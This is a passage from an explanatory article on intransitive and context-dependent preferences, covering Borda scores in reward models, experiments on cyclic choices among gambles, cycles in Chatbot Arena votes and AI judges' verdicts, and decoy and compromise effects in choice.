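The same problem affects the Elo ratings used in chess, which use the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo scores fail to recover the transitive part of some simple transitive games. The paper's alternative rating system predicted results in data from real games significantly better than Elo.

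### What changes when the assumptions fail

Borda scores depend on which options people compare and how often. Suppose B appears only a third as often as A and C in the three-option example, so people compare A with C three times as often as they compare either with B. The fit now puts C first, although none of the percentages has changed, because A's big win over B counts for less and its loss to C for more. Adding near-duplicates of a response can shift the scores similarly.

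The theorem still holds when some responses appear more often than others, if the Borda score gives the frequent ones more weight. It may not hold when developers choose to compare particular pairs more often. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that the usual proof requires the same number of votes on every pair, which public rankings of language models may not have.

A real reward model also calculates scores from features of the text, so changing one response's score changes others. This lets it score responses that nobody has judged, but it can also violate very basic guarantees. If everyone has a consistent ranking and prefers X to Y, then X has a higher Borda score, and a fit that can give each response any score puts X above Y. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model which adds up weighted features can put Y above X, because it has to use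 one set of weights for all comparisons and the weights that best fit the rest of the data may favor Y. The proof does not show that such cases are common.

Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's extra loss into a part that arises when the model's features are too crude to tell apart responses that people rate differently, and a part that arises when preferences among the responses it can tell apart have a cyclic component. Their lower bound on the first part falls as the features become richer, while a lower bound on the second rises because the model can distinguish more of the responses involved in cycles. In tests on the Jester and Sushi preference datasets and on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbots, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. In principle, extra features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because the model can be fitted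 without using them, so the higher totals with more features may reflect limits in the fitting.

### Is ranking by Borda score a mistake?

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the Condorcet winner, since three of the five prefer it to each of the other colours. But red has the highest Borda score, at 70% to blue's 60%, so a model trained in the standard way would favour red. The paper calls this counterintuitive. Liu and colleagues use the same pattern of rankings to show that a fully optimised model can choose a response that a majority likes less than another.

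But everyone in the example ranks red first or second, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda's rule favours widely acceptable options over divisive ones with a narrow majority behind them. For a chatbot that has to give similar answers to millions of users, a response that few people dislike may be better than one that 60% like best.

Borda scores also reflect the size of each majority. In the three-option cycle, every option loses to another, so a majority would object to any choice. A loses only narrowly, to C, and has by far the biggest win, so putting A first is reasonable. Putting C above B is harder to defend, because the only direct evidence about those two is that 60% prefer B. C scores higher because B does so badly against A, which matters little to someone choosing between B and C.

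Critics object that wide acceptability can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may partly explain why some models seem to give safe, average answers. If so, the blandness comes partly from how training combines judgements, not only from deliberate safety training.

Using margins makes the most sense when a large margin means that people care more, but often it doesn't. A percentage counts how many judgements went each way, so three people with a slight preference outweigh two with a strong one. A large margin can also mean that a difference was easy to see. People may reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake more consistently than one with a hidden error in its medical advice. In the example with unequal attention, B gets too much credit for a win that was merely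 easy to judge.

Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems discard the margins before fitting, by replacing the judgements on each pair with a single majority verdict. The fit then ranks responses by how many majorities they win, a method known as Copeland's rule. This would put A first in the example with unequal attention and blue first among the colours. Dong and colleagues cite a related result, that training on human feedback respects majorities and chooses the Condorcet winner if only one person judges each comparison. But in the three-option cycle each option wins one majority, so all three would tie, and A's 90% win over B would count for no more than the two 60% wins.

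## Do individual people have intransitive preferences?

A group can have a majority cycle even when each person in it has a consistent ranking. Psychologists test whether one person's preferences can form a cycle by asking that person to choose between the same options many times. Most of these experiments use small gambles.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles with five gambles:

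| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each prize as a number but each chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore those differences and take the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the list, but to take the better chance when the gambles were far apart.

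Eighteen Harvard students took a short preliminary test, and Tversky kept the eight who tended toward intransitive choices. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Six of the eight produced majority cycles. The first participant, for example, chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% of the time, and e over a 85% of the time. Tversky's statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five participants.

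Tversky explained such choices with a rule he called a *lexicographic semiorder*. The person first compares the options on the more important feature. If they differ on it by more than some threshold, the person chooses by that feature, and otherwise by the second. Suppose the chance of winning matters more than the prize, and the threshold is 2/24. The chances of a and c differ by 2/24, which is not more than the threshold, so the person chooses a for its bigger prize. They choose c over e for the same reason. But the chances of a and e differ by 4/24, so between those two they choose e, which has the better chance of winning.

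One participant described almost exactly this rule in an interview afterwards. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they said they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

The rule can be sensible when measurements are unreliable. An employer may care most about intelligence but treat a gap of three IQ points as meaningless and decide by experience instead. In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky screened 36 students, kept 15, and spaced the applicants' scores to suit the threshold each student seemed to use. About 31% of the triples were cyclic. The best-fitting transitive preferences would have produced about 20% through inconsistency alone, and the best-fitting semiorder about 30%.

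Tversky wanted to know whether reliable cycles were possible, not how common they were, so he chose people and options likely to produce them. The spacing of the options mattered a good deal. When 36 other students took a short version of the gambling test, 13 showed the pattern he was looking for, but only 6 did when the chances of winning were further apart, and 8 when the prizes were closer together.

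A person can also have cyclic preferences without ignoring any information. Suppose someone compares two options feature by feature, decides how much each difference counts, and adds up the results. Tversky proved that with three or more features, this method guarantees transitive preferences only if each difference counts in proportion to its size on the person's own scale. If a large difference counts for more than two differences half as large, some of the possible options must form a cycle.

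### A person whose ranking changes

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that Tversky's data do not show cyclic preferences, because a person's ranking may change from one moment to the next. In their example, a student offers his supervisor a choice of two meeting places three times a week, and she always picks the one closer to where she has just taught. Her rankings are:

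- Monday: alumni centre, library, coffee shop
- Wednesday: library, coffee shop, alumni centre
- Friday: coffee shop, alumni centre, library

These rankings follow the same pattern as those of the three people whose majorities formed a cycle. So over many weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time, even though her ranking is consistent on any given day.

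Regenwetter and colleagues therefore replaced weak stochastic transitivity with the *triangle inequality*. This test takes the 200% limit for a group of people with consistent rankings and applies it to one person whose ranking changes. The supervisor passes because her percentages add up to exactly 200%, but the three-option example fails because its percentages add up to 210%.

Data with no majority cycle can also violate the triangle inequality. Suppose another supervisor chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The majorities agree with the ranking A, B, C. But this supervisor chooses C over A 30% of the time, and 90%, 90% and 30% add up to 210%, which exceeds the limit of 200%. Someone with changing rankings who made each of the first two choices 90% of the time would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

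The percentages for Tversky's first participant add up to 215% around the loop of a, c and e. But with only 20 choices per pair, an excess of that size can easily arise by chance. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke the limit for at least one loop, and Regenwetter and colleagues found only one whose violations were clearly too large to be chance. They also point out that Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected Tversky's original test in 1985. Tversky had used the wrong distribution, and with the right one, only one participant significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

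The conclusion about these eight people still depends on the statistical method. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes a Bayesian analysis from 2014 that found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of them and against the triangle inequality for three.

Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used Tversky's gambles with updated prizes, a second set of cash gambles, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Each student chose between every pair in each set 20 times. Only one student broke the limits by a statistically significant amount, and did so in both cash sets. Chance alone would produce two or three such results in the 54 tests. The test was reasonably sensitive, since in simulations it detected about 77% of violations picked at random.

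Even if this account is right, one utility function cannot represent the supervisor's choices over the whole week, because she has a different one each day. A system whose data did not record the day could detect only the majority cycle.

### Separating errors from preferences

The triangle inequality allows for changes of mind but not for mistakes, such as misreading a gamble or pressing the wrong button. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives the example of someone who always ranks X above Y and Y above Z. They choose wrongly 10% of the time between X and Y, 10% between Y and Z, and 30% between X and Z. They therefore choose X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 90% and Z over X 30%, so they fail the test despite having one fixed, transitive ranking.

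The test can also pass someone who never has transitive preferences. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) describes a person who, about two-thirds of the time, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who has the opposite cycle the rest of the time. The resulting percentages are nearly the same as the supervisor's.

These examples show that percentages for separate pairs often cannot establish whether a person's preferences are intransitive. They are more informative when all three are above 50% *and* add up to more than 200%, as in the three-option example. If errors are random, occur less than half the time and are equally likely whichever option the person prefers, they pull every percentage towards 50%, so the total would be even higher without them. Changes of ranking and errors of this kind therefore could not explain such a total, even together.

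Birnbaum's method is to ask each question twice in the same session and treat any reversal as an error. If the chance of an error is e, the two answers differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability

2 × e × (1 − e).

An error rate of 10% therefore produces reversals 18% of the time, so researchers can estimate the error rate from how often reversals occur. They then look at each person's whole pattern of answers instead of one pair at a time.

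Asking the same questions twice is a good way to tell cyclic preferences from errors. With a 10% error rate on each question, someone with a consistent ranking gives cyclic answers to three questions about 9% of the time. The chance that they give the same cyclic answers both times is under 1%, compared with 53% for someone whose preferences really are cyclic.

Birnbaum and a colleague used this method on gambles like Tversky's, with prizes 100 times as large, and found that few people repeated cycles. They estimated that only about 1% of 327 participants had truly cyclic preferences among the three gambles they analysed. Of the 183 people who answered most consistently, 77% gave the same transitive ranking of all five gambles and another 9% gave the reverse ranking.

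Birnbaum agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues that the evidence for Tversky's cycles is weak, but disagrees about why people's choices vary. Their statistical test assumes that each answer is independent of the others, as if the person drew a new ranking for every question. If so, answers should be no more alike in neighbouring rounds than in distant ones. In the data from Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment, Birnbaum found that rounds closer together were more alike for 15 of the 18 students. This suggests that preferences drift slowly and that answers also contain errors. One of the students also gave the same cyclic answers about four gambles in 12 of the 20 rounds, although the triangle test had not rejected transitivity for that student. Birnbaum cautions that this could still be chance, because such a pattern might have appeared in any of several sets of four gambles.

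Birnbaum also doubts that people use Tversky's rule, the lexicographic semiorder. People using it would compare only the differences between gambles, so a probability that is the same in both should not affect their choice. But 95% of people preferred a 5% chance of $4.25 (otherwise $3.25) to a 5% chance of $7.25 (otherwise $1.25). When the chance of the larger prize was 95% in both gambles, only 7% preferred the first. Birnbaum suggests that any real cycles in Tversky's experiment arose because two slightly different discs looked identical.

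Ranyard and colleagues are more favourable to Tversky. They compared models of choice on data from his experiment and four replications. A model that predicts majority cycles fit best for two-thirds of the participants for whom the models made predictions. For about a fifth of all participants, a model that weighs every difference did significantly better than one with a threshold.

### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

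Stronger evidence of cycles came from a different set of lotteries. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, started from a mathematical puzzle in which each of three lotteries is likely to pay more than the next. In one of their triples, each lottery has three equally likely prizes:

| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 |

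Lottery X pays more than lottery Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore have cyclic preferences.

One hundred students at the University of Warwick made every choice in 11 triples of lotteries twice, and each played one of their chosen lotteries for real money. About 59% of their answers to this triple were cyclic. The average was 26.5% across ten of the triples and 6% in the eleventh, a control.

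The average proves little by itself, because two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic, so random answers would produce cycles 25% of the time. The repetitions are more informative. Students gave the same pattern both times on 366 of 1,000 occasions, and 117 of those patterns were cycles. The students who changed their answers least also had more cycles than the others, although we would expect them to have fewer if carelessness were the cause.

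But most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one in the puzzle. Students tended to choose Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z, so they were not simply picking the likelier winner.

*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) allowed for errors and for differences between people, and still found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 triples. It estimated that 51%, 34% and 38% of participants had cyclic preferences in those triples, all in this unexpected direction. The average for that direction across all 11 triples was 18%. The 51% figure is uncertain because it is for the triple in the table, where the model fitted the data poorly. The students had also ranked the three lotteries in each triple between the two rounds of choices, which may have changed some preferences. In his reply, *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*,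 Butler (2020) said that the reanalysis generally supported the original evidence, and that the experiment had not depended on cycles running in a particular direction.

These cycles are sensitive to small changes in the lotteries. In another triple, Butler and Pogrebna swapped the smallest prizes of X and Z, making X's £5 and Z's £3, and raised Z's top prize to £30. The number of cyclic patterns fell from 119 out of 200 to 42.

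Birnbaum later used the same lotteries to find out whether a few people have cyclic preferences consistently or many people have them occasionally. Twenty-two participants made each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. Most participants' data were consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen showed evidence that their preferences had changed during the experiment.

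### Evidence from response times

People usually answer faster and more consistently when they have a strong preference, so a slow choice is more likely to be an error. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, a Lancaster University working paper, use this to separate preferences from noise. They count how often someone chooses A and how often B within a given time, such as one second. If the person chooses A more often than B within every time limit, they conclude that the person prefers A. The conclusion holds for any noise that averages to zero, provided that stronger preferences produce faster answers.

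This test can distinguish the supervisor with changing rankings from someone with a real cycle. The supervisor ranks the alumni centre one place above the library on Mondays and Fridays, but two places below it on Wednesdays. If she answers faster when the places are further apart in her ranking, her fastest choices favour the library even though most of her choices favour the alumni centre. The test is then inconclusive for that pair. If her speed did not depend on the strength of her preference, she would pass the test on all three pairs and appear to have a real cycle.

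The researchers applied the test to two earlier experiments, with 60 and 30 participants, in which each person made every choice between gambles at least 20 times. In the smaller experiment, one participant's majorities around a loop of three gambles were 55%, 80% and 60%, and another's were 65%, 90% and 60%. Both sets of majorities form a cycle, but only the second participant's passed the test on all three pairs.

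The test determined every preference in 21% of loops in the larger experiment and 54% in the smaller one. Of those loops, an average of 19% per person were cycles in the larger experiment and 14% in the smaller one. The rate varied widely between people, ranging from zero to 50% in the smaller experiment.

In many of these cycles, people accepted a series of small trade-offs but rejected their combined effect. For example, they repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then preferred the original gamble, with its large prize, to the one they had reached. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to Tversky's, but in both, people judged several small steps differently from one large step.

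### What the evidence supports

A transitive ranking, with some errors and gradual changes, describes most people's choices between most small gambles well. But some people repeat the same cycle too often for errors to explain, and they may make up as many as half of the participants when the lotteries are carefully chosen. A low rate of cycles on one set of options therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

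Nearly all of this evidence comes from choices between gambles that differ only in their prizes and chances. The main exception is Tversky's experiment on choices between college applicants. Two answers from a chatbot can differ in accuracy, length, tone and much else. Tversky's theorem suggests that cycles can arise more easily when options differ in more features, but we cannot infer from experiments on gambles how often people have cyclic preferences among written answers.

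## How common are cycles in the data used to train and evaluate language models?

Preference data for language models usually combine judgements from many people, and AI judges now supply many of the labels. Combining judgements can produce cycles even when each person is consistent, and a single judge can produce them through the way it combines several criteria.

### How consistent judgements produce a cycle

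Suppose three answers to a medical question rank as follows on three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

If three judges vote on each pair, one considering only accuracy, one only clarity and one only brevity, the majority votes form the same cycle as the three people's rankings did earlier. A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785, but Ramon Llull had noticed in the 13th century that voting can turn consistent rankings into an inconsistent result.

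A single judge will also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if the judge compares each pair on all three criteria and picks the answer that wins on more of them. Asking again would not remove the cycle, because the judge is applying the rule correctly every time.

The cycle arises because the judge counts how many criteria each answer wins on and ignores the margins, which is a simple case of what Tversky's theorem describes. A judge who scored each answer on each criterion and chose the one with the higher total could not produce a cycle. Labelling instructions can therefore affect how many cycles a dataset contains. For example, telling judges to choose the answer that is "better in most respects" allows cycles that telling them to compare total scores would prevent.

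### Why a cycle somewhere is likely

Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become almost unavoidable in large sets of responses if people's rankings are random enough. If at least three labellers each rank n responses at random, then

chance of a majority cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂ × n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of having no cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as n grows.

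A short calculation for three labellers shows why. There are six ways to rank three responses, so three labellers can have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. Only 12 of these, or one in 18, produce a cycle, because a cycle requires the labellers to hold the three rankings in the table above, one each, or the reverses of those three. If we divide all the responses into separate groups of three, random rankings make the groups independent, so the chance that no group contains a cycle is 17/18 raised to the power of the number of groups. That is 56% for 30 responses and 0.3% for 300. The chance of avoiding cycles altogether is lower still, because responses from different groups can also form cycles.

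The calculation assumes that each labeller is equally likely to hold any possible ranking, which social choice theorists call *impartial culture*. Under this assumption, labellers share no idea of what makes a response good, and each is as likely to prefer gibberish to a correct answer as the other way round.

Liu and colleagues say this assumption is often unrealistic, and extend the theorem to the Luce model, where some responses are more popular than others. Each response has a weight. A labeller picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next favourite from the rest in the same way, and so on. Cycles still become almost certain as the number of responses grows, provided the weights stay within fixed limits.

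But this extension is weak evidence against reward models. In the Luce model, the chance that a labeller ranks X above Y is X's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward model could therefore represent the preferences of the whole population perfectly. The cycles appear because a few labellers are an imperfect sample of that population. If three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1, three labellers produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, and the chance falls towards zero as more labellers join. By contrast, if a population divides equally among the three rankings in the table, as in Condorcet's example, adding labellers only makes the cycle clearer. We need data to tell whether real populations resemble the Luce model or Condorcet's example.

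The theorem also concerns whether there is a cycle anywhere among the responses, not what share of triples are cyclic. With three labellers and random rankings, an average of one triple in 18 is cyclic, however many responses there are. Ten responses contain 120 triples, of which about 7 are cyclic on average, and a hundred responses contain 161,700, of which about 9,000 are. A developer who compares four responses to each prompt has only four triples per prompt, so even random rankings would produce a cycle for at most 22% of prompts.

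A cycle doesn't have to involve the best responses, either. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three of four responses form a cycle, but the fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the votes. A system looking for the best response can choose the fourth and ignore the cycle. They prove that, if there are no ties, any set of responses divides into ordered tiers. Each tier is either a single response or a cycle, and its responses beat everything in the tiers below, so a cycle prevents a clear choice only if it is in the top tier.

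Under the random models, the chance that one response beats all others also approaches zero as the number of responses, n, grows, but much more slowly. With three labellers it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses makes such a winner only about ten times less likely.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* measured the cyclic component, the part of the log-odds that no scores can reproduce, in human votes from Chatbot Arena. The study started with 57,477 votes comparing 64 language models. It excluded ties, which were 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 74 such pairs, covering 32 models and 15,001 votes.

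The cyclic component made up 4.2% of the squared size of the log-odds, compared with 58% in the three-option example. Some cyclic component would appear even if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true, because a percentage based on a few hundred votes is imprecise. To measure this effect, the study fitted Bradley-Terry scores and used them to simulate the votes 2,000 times, with the same number of votes on each pair. The simulated cyclic share averaged 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). Chance therefore probably accounts for more than half of the cyclic component, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

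The best scores had a loss 0.0034 bits per comparison higher than the observed percentages, or about 0.0013 bits higher after a correction for noise. Both differences are tiny compared with the one-bit loss from predicting 50% for an evenly split vote. The extra loss in the three-option example is about 100 times the corrected figure. For two evenly matched models, an extra loss of 0.0013 bits corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in the predicted win rate.

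The result depends somewhat on how researchers treat the data. It remained significant when the minimum was 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100. Counting each tie as half a win for both models weakened the evidence to p = 0.06, and also including pairs with few votes eliminated it. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where the cyclic share was 8.1%, compared with the 4.5% that noise would explain. Mathematical prompts showed no excess. Neither finding is conclusive, because there were too few votes on each topic.

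A larger limitation is that the analysis compares models rather than individual responses. Each percentage combines votes from many people on many prompts, which can create a cyclic component. For example, if we replace accuracy, clarity and brevity in the table with coding, poetry and history, three models could form a cycle even if people agreed about every individual response. Combining votes can also hide cycles, because those that run in opposite directions on different prompts cancel out. The platform also chose which models to compare. We therefore cannot tell from the 4.2% figure how often people have cyclic preferences among three responses to the same prompt.

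### Human labels on individual responses

Liu and colleagues, the Chatbot Arena study and the studies of AI judges below do not report how many cycles occur in human labels on individual responses. Counting them requires people to judge all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt. Distinguishing cycles from errors also requires several judgements on each pair, which are expensive to collect and not needed to train a reward model.

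Some datasets cannot contain a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. One of its sources infers preferences from the scores that readers gave to comments on Reddit and Stack Exchange, and labels a comment as preferred to an earlier one if the later comment has a higher score. If A has a higher score than B and B has a higher score than C, then A has a higher score than C, so these labels are transitive whatever readers would have chosen in direct comparisons.

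If a dataset's makers ask each person to rate or rank the responses and then convert the results into pairs, each person's labels will be transitive. The labels therefore provide no evidence that the person would have chosen consistently when comparing pairs directly.

### Cycles in AI judges' verdicts

Researchers can test AI judges for cycles more easily, because a judge can compare every pair cheaply. As in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, random answers would produce a cycle in one triple out of four.

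Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare chatbots' answers to instructions from AlpacaEval, a common test. They used four sets of three chatbots, showed each pair of answers in both orders, and averaged each judge's verdicts. Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on long answers, asking for each verdict three times and taking the majority. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested two of Meta's Llama 3 models on responses from UltraFeedback, a training dataset.

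Errors alone could produce cycles at these rates. If a judge has a fixed ranking and gets each comparison wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of a cycle is

e × (1 − e).

The last column of the table gives the error rate that would produce the reported number of cycles.

| Judge | Material | Rate of cycles | Error rate that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 4.0–8.5% | 4–9% |
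| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 20.9–22.9% | 30–35% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Long answers | 12.2% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Long answers | 15.3% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B | UltraFeedback | 7.6% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | 10.8% | 12% |

Every cycle rate is below the 25% expected from random answers, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's is only slightly below it. The other models' rates are between about a sixth and three-fifths of the random rate.

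The one-in-four benchmark is only approximate for some of these figures. Jahan and colleagues treat some triples as untestable, such as those where B beats both A and C. If their rates exclude these triples, random answers would produce cycles in a third or a half of the rest, which would mean their judges did better than the table suggests. Tripathi and colleagues count every case in which the judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C, which could include ties between A and C.

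These judges date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4-Turbo was far more consistent than GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the larger Llama 3 model was more consistent than the smaller one, so current judges may well produce fewer cycles. But a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate. Jahan and colleagues' three judges each agreed with human preferences between 68% and 69% of the time, but one produced three times as many cycles as another.

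One cause of the cycles is sensitivity to the order of the answers. For more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts depended on which answer came first. GPT-4-Turbo was much less sensitive to order, and Xu and colleagues found that some of its cycles remained even when order affected none of the three verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most common when the three chatbots were about equally good. Errors could explain this, since they are more likely in close comparisons, but so could a judge that weighs several criteria. Asking the judge to reason before answering made it less sensitive to order but increased the number of cycles.

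Tripathi and colleagues found some evidence that judging by multiple criteria contributes to cycles. When they told the Llama 3 judges to consider only how well a response followed instructions, the rate of cycles fell from 10.8% to 8.5% for the smaller model and from 7.6% to 6.0% for the larger one. This may be because the deciding criterion is less likely to change between comparisons when the question is narrower, but the narrower question could also just be easier to answer.

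Cycles on individual prompts can disappear when the results are combined. Xu and colleagues compared 20 chatbots and found no majority cycles once they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions. The averages still did not fit Bradley-Terry scores exactly. GPT-4-Turbo rated two chatbots as equal, so they should have had the same win rate against a third, but one won 72% of the time and the other 68%. Xu and colleagues also ranked the chatbots by their win rates against a single opponent, using each chatbot as the opponent in turn. Exact Bradley-Terry scores would give the same ranking for every opponent, but only 20% of the chatbots kept the same position throughout.

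### Several rankings in one model

Some researchers treat cycles in AI judges' preferences as mistakes and remove the labels involved. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* instead suggests that a model may have several consistent rankings and use different ones on different occasions.

In the study, seven open-weight models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each task. Each model compared every pair in both orders and with four versions of the instructions. The violations of strong stochastic transitivity persisted when the researchers analyzed one version and one order at a time, so neither the wording nor the order could explain them.

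The researchers then fitted a model with up to five lists of Bradley-Terry scores. For each comparison, this model draws one list at random, with some lists more likely than others, and usually chooses according to that list's scores but occasionally tosses a coin. In the fit to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about cities, the most common list ranked Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, 41st out of 50. Two other lists, which together accounted for 41% of the answers, ranked it third. DeepSeek seemed to have several conflicting beliefs about Denver rather than one vague belief.

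Three lists were also required to describe human votes on the moral dilemmas, which asked whom a driverless car should sacrifice. The list with the most weight, 59%, prioritized saving children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, prioritized doctors and executives over them. Only one list was required for the answers from Google's Gemma 4 31B, and it resembled the human list with the most weight. Combining the votes of groups with such different rankings can produce a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox.

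The researchers also used the lists to predict choices between pairs they had left out when fitting the model. In most cases, several lists predicted these choices at least as well as one list did, with the largest gains for moral dilemmas and half-lives.

Better predictions do not prove that a language model contains separate rankings. According to the study, noise affecting several items together could produce similar data, and nobody has independently checked what the lists represent. In simulations, the method recovered up to four lists reliably but did worse with five.

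We cannot infer from these results how often the models produced cycles, because strong stochastic transitivity can fail without a cycle. The benchmark of one in four therefore does not apply. A model that chose by tossing a fair coin would produce many cycles in single answers, but over enough answers its percentages would all approach 50% and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

If AI judges do switch between rankings, a developer who collects one verdict per pair will mix labels from different rankings and may find cycles among them. Collecting more verdicts per pair would reduce the noise in the percentages but would not remove any cyclic component that the mixture creates.

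## What happens when a choice depends on the other options offered?

Adding a third option can change how people choose between the first two. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) rules this out, because under it a new option takes the same proportion of every other option's share. A weaker condition, *regularity*, requires only that adding an option never raises another option's chance of being chosen. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* notes that data that violate regularity also violate IIA, but the reverse isn't always true.

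### Three ways a new option changes a choice

The *similarity effect* occurs when a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles. *RLHF and IIA* gives the example of three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people love dogs and half love cats, "dog" and "cat" each get 50% when they are the only options. Adding "feline" should leave "dog" at 50% and split the cat lovers, with 25% choosing each word. IIA would instead keep the odds of "dog" over "cat" at 1:1, and since "feline" is as good as "cat", each word would get a third. The cat lovers' split breaks IIA because it raises those odds to 2:1. It satisfies regularity because adding "feline" doesn't increase the share of "dog" or "cat".

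Gérard Debreu raised this problem in 1960. According to *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982), Rumelhart and Greeno showed the effect in individuals' choices in 1971.

In the *attraction effect*, the new option is a decoy that is clearly worse than one existing option but not clearly worse than the other. *Attraction to similar options* describes a cinema that sells a small popcorn for $3 and a large one for $6.50. If the cinema adds a medium popcorn for $7, almost nobody should buy it, because the large one is bigger and cheaper. But the large popcorn now looks like a good deal, and more people choose it over the small one.

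Huber and colleagues discovered the effect by asking 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, each described by two features. In one comparison between groups, 44% chose a particular car when there were two cars, and 66% chose it when a decoy was added. The effect was much smaller when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. The options that the decoys were meant to help received 56% of choices with the decoys and 53% without them. The researchers suggest that many students repeated their earlier answers.

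*Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992) reports a similar pattern with microwave ovens from a shopping catalogue. Sixty people chose between a small Emerson at about $71 and a larger Panasonic at about $117, and another sixty could also choose a slightly larger Panasonic at about $180.

| Oven | Share of two | Share of three | Share of three under IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson, $71 | 57% | 27% | 50% |
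| Panasonic, $117 | 43% | 60% | 37% |
| Panasonic, $180 | – | 13% | 13% |

The cheaper Panasonic's share rose, which violates regularity as well as IIA. Everyone had studied all the ovens beforehand, so they learned nothing new about the market from the third option. The result was only just statistically significant.

The Emerson was ahead in the first menu and behind in the second. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* points out that this reversal cannot happen if each option has a single value and a higher value always makes an option more likely to be chosen. In such a model, a new option can shrink the other options' shares but can't reverse their order.

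The *compromise effect* is the tendency to favour options in the middle. Simonson and Tversky used three Minolta cameras that cost $170, $240 and $470. According to *Deviations of rational choice*, people who chose between only the two cheaper cameras picked each about half the time. With all three available, about a quarter chose the cheapest, half the middle one and a quarter the most expensive. The odds of choosing the middle camera over the cheapest doubled, which breaks IIA. The effect also breaks regularity if the middle camera's share rises, but these figures are too rounded to show whether it did.

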